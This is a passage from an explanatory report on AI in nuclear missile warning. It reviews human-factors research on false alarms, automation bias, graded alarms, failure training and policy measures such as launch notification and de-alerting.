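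In November, the Center published a more conditional view by Agahi, who gives more attention to possible benefits such as fewer false missile tracks and earlier detection of broken sensors. In Agahi's view, whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer depends on its reliability and on whether it supports human judgement or replaces it. However, a system can gradually replace judgement while the procedures still describe it as support.

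The disagreement comes partly from different definitions of nuclear AI. Scharre and Depp discuss the Pentagon's priorities for nuclear operations, while Williams also includes intelligence, cyber operations and other tools that could influence a leader in a crisis. The public evidence fits Scharre and Depp's description of current priorities better, since the examples of AI in missile warning are mostly plans and development projects. Williams's broader definition is more useful for finding risks, because an intelligence program outside NC3 could still lead a president to believe a false alarm was real.

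## Ways to reduce false alarms and misplaced trust

Most ways of reducing false alarms and misplaced trust either increase the chance of missing an attack or use up some of the few minutes available for a decision. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, unless the sensors also improve. An extra check can remove false alarms without adding misses, but only if officers finish it before they have to act.

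Commanders can save time by taking reversible steps while they check an alarm. Strategic Air Command did this with its bombers in June 1980, though its later rule required an extra check first, which delayed the bombers' preparations somewhat. Preparing before an alarm is confirmed is also risky if the other country detects the preparations.

### When a stricter alarm catches more

People may ignore an alarm that sounds too often, which complicates the trade-off between false alarms and misses. Suppose a sensitive alarm catches 99% of real events, but its users respond to only 70% of its alarms. They will act on about 69% of the events. If a stricter alarm catches 90% of events and its users respond to 95% of its alarms, they will act on about 86%.

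Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) found a similar pattern in a laboratory study, *Do we really need more stages?*, which compared several alarm designs while participants also worked on another task. Participant and alarm together missed the least when the alarm was a simple on-off design with a strict threshold, although the alarm itself missed more.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* supports a lower threshold. Its student pilots did better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss, and it concluded that alerts prone to misses appear to harm performance. Both results can be right, because the best threshold depends on how many alarms people would otherwise ignore. If warning officers respond to 99% of alarms however often they sound, the sensitive alarm in the example is again the better one, because they act on 98% of events instead of 89%.

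### Alarms graded by likelihood

Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe two ways to counter the cry-wolf effect. One is an alarm that shows how likely a real event is, and the other is access to data that operators can use to check the alarm.

A graded alarm might use yellow for weak evidence and red for strong evidence, so that people can ignore weak alerts without learning to ignore strong ones. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested this with 44 students in the simulated chemical plant. Each system gave 68 alerts for every 100 containers, and the students could not check whether an alert was true. With the binary alarm, 43% of alerts were true. With the three-colour alarm, 18% of yellow alerts, 50% of amber alerts and 88% of red alerts were true.

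| Alarm | Average responses | Needless repairs | Faults ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | 38 of 68 | 22 | 13 |
| Yellow and red | 12 of 52 yellow, 16 of 16 red | 10 | 12 |
| Yellow, amber and red | 1 of 34 yellow, 12 of 18 amber, 16 of 16 red | 9 | 9 |

*The last two columns are estimates from the average responses, assuming that students could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour*

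Graded alarms roughly halved needless repairs. The researchers found no significant difference in misses, which are usually the more dangerous error. They suspected that students with three colours had treated yellow as green, which made the graded alarm work like a simple one with a stricter threshold. The later result from Zirk and colleagues fits this suspicion, since their strict on-off alarm also improved decisions.

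Other experiments found little or no benefit. The student pilots did no better with three alert levels than with two. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a thesis from Flinders University, people performed about equally well with graded and yes-or-no advice, and made poor use of both. Bartlett and McCarley also found, in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, that changing how an aid presented its judgement did not help people combine it with their own.

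Graded advice can even make performance worse. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students search images of baggage for weapons. When the aid was right 90% of the time, students with graded advice did worse than students with simple advice, and worse than the aid would have done alone. Only six students worked with the aid at that reliability, so the study needs repeating.

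All these graded alarms warned of fairly common events. In the chemical plant and the baggage task, 30% of cases were real, whereas in peacetime even a missile alarm based on strong evidence will usually be false. A red label could therefore lead officers to believe a false alarm, as the "high reliability" rating could have led Petrov to do in 1983. A yellow label could lead them to miss a real attack if they had learned to ignore yellow alarms and the attack first appeared as weak evidence. Grading is most useful for deciding which alarms to check first, and using it to leave some unchecked is riskier.

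### Sensor data beside the computer's verdict

Displaying the original sensor readings addresses both alarm fatigue and automation bias, because officers can check an alarm rather than simply obey or ignore it. In the chemical-plant experiments, access to such data almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect, but the effect partly returned when workload increased.

The data also helped students notice when the alarm had missed something. Manzey and colleagues found that students checked almost none of the green lights when 98% of them were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. Students who also had another task checked only about 9% after the same drop in accuracy. A raw display therefore protects less well against misses when its users are busy.

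Manzey and colleagues call the students' habit of checking nearly every unreliable alarm "over-checking" and count it as wasted effort, but the same caution would be sensible in missile warning.

The readings must reach the officer by a route that the suspected fault cannot affect. The direct sensor displays met this condition in June 1980. Two screens driven by the same AI model would not meet it, because a fault in the model could affect both. The readings must also be quick to understand, unlike the display of the airliner's altitude aboard USS Vincennes.

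### Guiding a commander's attention

An officer can also miss important information while looking at another part of the screen. Software can track his eyes and highlight a change he has not noticed. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar tested this in *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), using a simulated command centre and 25 volunteers, mostly students in military training or the university's corps of cadets.

Each participant protected a convoy by directing three drones to search for enemy missiles and requesting air strikes on the threats they found. The participant had three large wall displays and a tabletop screen, with an eye tracker in front of the main map. When something important happened, such as the loss of a drone, the software alerted the participant only if they did not look at the relevant area within three seconds. It did this by displaying a message, changing a colour or making a box blink.

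Each participant completed one mission with these cues and one without, and about half had the cues first. The researchers interrupted each mission twice with other work, then brought the participant back just as they had to make a decision about the convoy. The mission score depended on the convoy's remaining health (50%), the time taken (35%) and the number of late air strikes reported (15%).

Overall, participants scored significantly higher with the cues, but only those who had already completed a mission without them improved. Participants who had the cues first scored about the same in both missions. Jei and colleagues suggest that people may benefit more from the cues once they know the task.

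The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, in which the cues help beginners too and practice also raises scores. Suppose the cues and one mission of practice each add five points. Participants who get the cues in the second mission will improve by ten points, because both effects help in that mission. Those who get the cues in the first mission will score the same in both, because practice will help in the second. Jei and colleagues recommend a new study in which each person works under only one condition, which would remove the effect of practice.

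The cues did not significantly speed up decisions after an interruption. For complex decisions, the median time was 7 seconds with the cues and 11 without, but times varied widely. The cues caused little annoyance, and 88% of participants said they had not noticed them. This is encouraging for alarm fatigue but makes it harder to explain how the cues helped.

Eye tracking has practical limits. The equipment could not be calibrated properly for two participants' missions with cues, and cues on the map don't help someone who is looking at another display. More importantly, the software had information about which events were real. It can help officers notice information they have overlooked, but it doesn't correct wrong information. If false missiles appeared on a warning display, the same software would direct the officer's attention to them.

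### Training with a machine that fails

People who have only seen a machine work well may not check it. Trainers can warn them that it sometimes fails, or let them experience the failures. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two methods in an experiment with 24 engineering students who operated a simulated spacecraft's life-support system.

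A computer aid reported faults in the system, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. All the students heard that it could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

| | Only warned of failures | Experienced misses in training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault the aid did not report | 80% | 18% |
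| Missed the next fault the aid did not report | 22% | 18% |

*Errors of omission in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues*

Experiencing failures in training made a large difference at the first miss but almost none at the second, because the other group had apparently learned the same lesson from one real failure. For nuclear warning, the difference at the first miss matters more, since a country may not survive that miss to learn from it.

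The training did not protect students against a wrong diagnosis. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end of the test, about three-quarters of the students followed the diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. A fifth of these students had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. An earlier experiment by the same researchers produced the reverse pattern. Students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

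Trainers should therefore include every kind of failure they want people to catch. A warning officer would need to practise with false attacks on the display, real attacks that the display misses, and wrong assessments of real launches. This training takes time and makes people check more. The students who had experienced misses requested about a third more information while the aid was silent. If failures are much more common in training than on duty, officers could also learn to distrust a good system.

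We don't know how long the benefit lasts. These students took the test on the day they trained, but a warning officer might wait years for a serious failure. Parasuraman and Manzey are pessimistic about training in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and the wrong diagnosis in this experiment supports their view. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the West Point result suggests such training "could be effective", but that study did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

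Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and cannot do. Their main example is Tesla's driver-assistance software. In 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and added more alerts to keep drivers attentive, but it required no training, and drivers could easily ignore the instructions. American regulators opened an investigation into the update the following April. Military organisations can require training and tests, but they would have to repeat them whenever an update changed how the system fails.

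### Judging before seeing the advice

An officer could record a judgement from the sensor data before seeing the computer's assessment. This is meant to reduce automation bias, since the officer has to examine the evidence without an answer to copy. It also gives the commander a more independent opinion.

Having an officer judge before seeing the computer's assessment could greatly reduce the number of false alarms he confirms. Suppose the computer gives 60 false alarms, and an officer judging alone would mistake 1 in 20 of them for an attack. If his errors are independent of the computer's, he will confirm three. If he sees the assessment first and follows it two-thirds of the time, as students did with wrong instructions in the 1999 flight simulator, he will confirm 40.

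In the surveys of the public and West Point cadets, every respondent who received advice gave a first answer before seeing it, so the surveys cannot show whether this order reduced automation bias. Answering first may have encouraged people to defend their answers and reject good advice, and it takes time. A commander who dismissed every alarm the officer doubted would also miss more attacks, so disagreement is better used as a reason to check again.

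Structured questioning means asking a fixed set of questions before accepting advice. Questions of this kind revealed that the missile warnings of June 1980 were false. They could also help prevent the wrong diagnoses that failure training did not, because they make a person explain why the evidence supports the answer.

In an article on AI and decisions to use military force, Heng argues that governments need people and institutions that challenge assumptions and groupthink. The article raises this as a subject for research and does not measure the effect on errors. A few questions about independent evidence are more practical than a long list, which would be hard to use in a few minutes and which officers might answer mechanically after hundreds of false alarms.

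### Separating assessment from response

Keeping assessment separate from response, as Hart and Goldwater recommended, protects the assessment from the urgency of the response. Captain Rogers did not have this separation aboard Vincennes.

The June 1980 false alarms show the benefits and drawbacks of separating the people who assess warnings from those who respond to them. NORAD's separate judgement helped to end the alert, but officers also spent time finding out why their screens differed. Separation works best when those responding can see the evidence and the assessors' doubts as well as their verdict. There is little research on this arrangement, so the case for it rests mainly on practical judgement.

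### Reporting false alarms

Judging whether a repair has worked requires knowing how often the fault occurred before. If equipment sends out false information 2.5 times a year on average, in line with NORAD's estimate, a repair that did nothing would still be followed by a year without a false alarm about 8% of the time, and by two such years in a row less than 1% of the time.

Useful reports would also cover errors that officers caught quickly, since the same fault could be harder to recognise next time. Officers will hide such errors if they expect punishment. Petrov said that investigators tried to blame him after the 1983 alarm, which is unlikely to have encouraged others to report problems.

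Publishing the reports would let outsiders judge the risk, but it could also reveal weaknesses to an enemy. A government could share the details only with cleared investigators and publish yearly totals, as the United States did until the 1980s. More reports may make a system look worse at first, and if officials treat a low count as success, people have a reason not to report.

### Fail-safe reviews

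A fail-safe review looks for faults before they cause an alarm. Williams, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes such reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. The United States conducted one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022.

Williams argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test the technology adequately. Commercial companies also develop most AI, and it affects many systems at once, so a review limited to launch controls would be too narrow.

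No experiment measures how many accidents such reviews prevent. Reviewers examining NORAD before 1979 might have questioned its filler messages and its tests on live equipment. But a review helps only if someone has the authority and budget to act on it, and NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer without getting one.

Reviewers also need access to secret systems and, for AI, to a company's models and test results. A review every few years could soon be out of date if developers replace a model every few months. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations update their policies as their technology changes, which would mean reviewing major updates before officers use them.

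### Launch notification

Some false alarms are caused by launches of real rockets that are not meant as attacks. Countries can help prevent these alarms by announcing launches in advance. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement extended this to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, with at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and impact area.

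With advance notice of launches, American officers would have known to expect the four missiles that a Soviet submarine fired in March 1980. Notification costs little and requires no change to the sensors or their thresholds.

Launch notifications can fail to reach the right people, as apparently happened with Norway's in 1995. Governments need to test the whole route a notice takes to the duty officer as carefully as they test the warning system. Notification agreements also need to cover the right weapons. The 2005 agreement between India and Pakistan to announce ballistic missile tests did not include cruise missiles, such as the one India accidentally fired in 2022.

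An attacker could also announce a test to disguise a real launch, much as Egypt called its build-up an exercise in 1973. Officers should treat a notice as evidence about the launch it describes and keep checking the number of missiles, their origin and their path. Launch notices also don't prevent a faulty computer from reporting missiles that don't exist.

### Shared warning data

Countries can also share what their sensors detect. In June 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would work together and receive launch data from both countries. The center never opened. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed it, and relations between the countries later worsened.

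Russia and the United States had briefly tried something similar around New Year 2000, when Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch for false warnings caused by computers misreading the new date. This showed that the officers could work together for a few weeks, but it did not show whether they would trust each other's data in a crisis.

Shared data would have been most useful to Russia, whose satellites did not watch the American missile fields continuously. American data could have helped Russian officers identify a research rocket or an unexpected test. The data would have been much weaker evidence that no American attack was under way, because a country planning a surprise attack would have reason to hide it. Sharing can also reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot detect, so governments might exchange only processed data, which officers cannot check as thoroughly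 as raw data.

### More time to decide

Better warning can give leaders more minutes to decide, but a country that doesn't depend on launch under attack can wait for proof that an attack is real. One proposal is to drop the option from war plans and retaliate only after warheads have exploded. Another, called de-alerting, would make a quick launch physically impossible, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. In 2013, the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack in its plans while keeping the ability to do it.

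The model by Barrett and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much extra time would help. If alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, as in the earlier example, ten more minutes would cut the share still unresolved at the deadline from about 40% to 2% in an apparent submarine attack at close range. If leaders already had 20 minutes, ten more would cut the share from about 0.3% to 0.02%. These figures assume that a difficult alarm is as likely to be resolved in its fifteenth minute as in its first, which is probably too optimistic.

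The main objection is that waiting could weaken deterrence. An attacker who knows that American missiles will stay in their silos can plan to destroy them there. The attacker might also destroy command posts and communications, so that a president could not use the surviving forces properly. If the missiles might launch before the warheads arrive, the attacker cannot count on either result. Supporters of launch under attack therefore think the option helps prevent war even if no president ever uses it.

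Wright answers that the submarines would be enough to deter an attack. This answer would be weaker if an enemy learned to find them or to cut them off from the President. Defenders of the current policy can reasonably ask for better communications before giving up the option.

A president could privately plan to wait and still keep much of the deterrent effect, because an attacker would not know about the plan. That would make a mistaken American launch less likely, but it would not reassure Russia or give its leaders a reason to wait too. De-alerting could reassure both countries if inspectors could verify it, although the two might race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis. The private plan is easier to adopt because it needs no agreement or new equipment, but the next president could reverse it just as easily.
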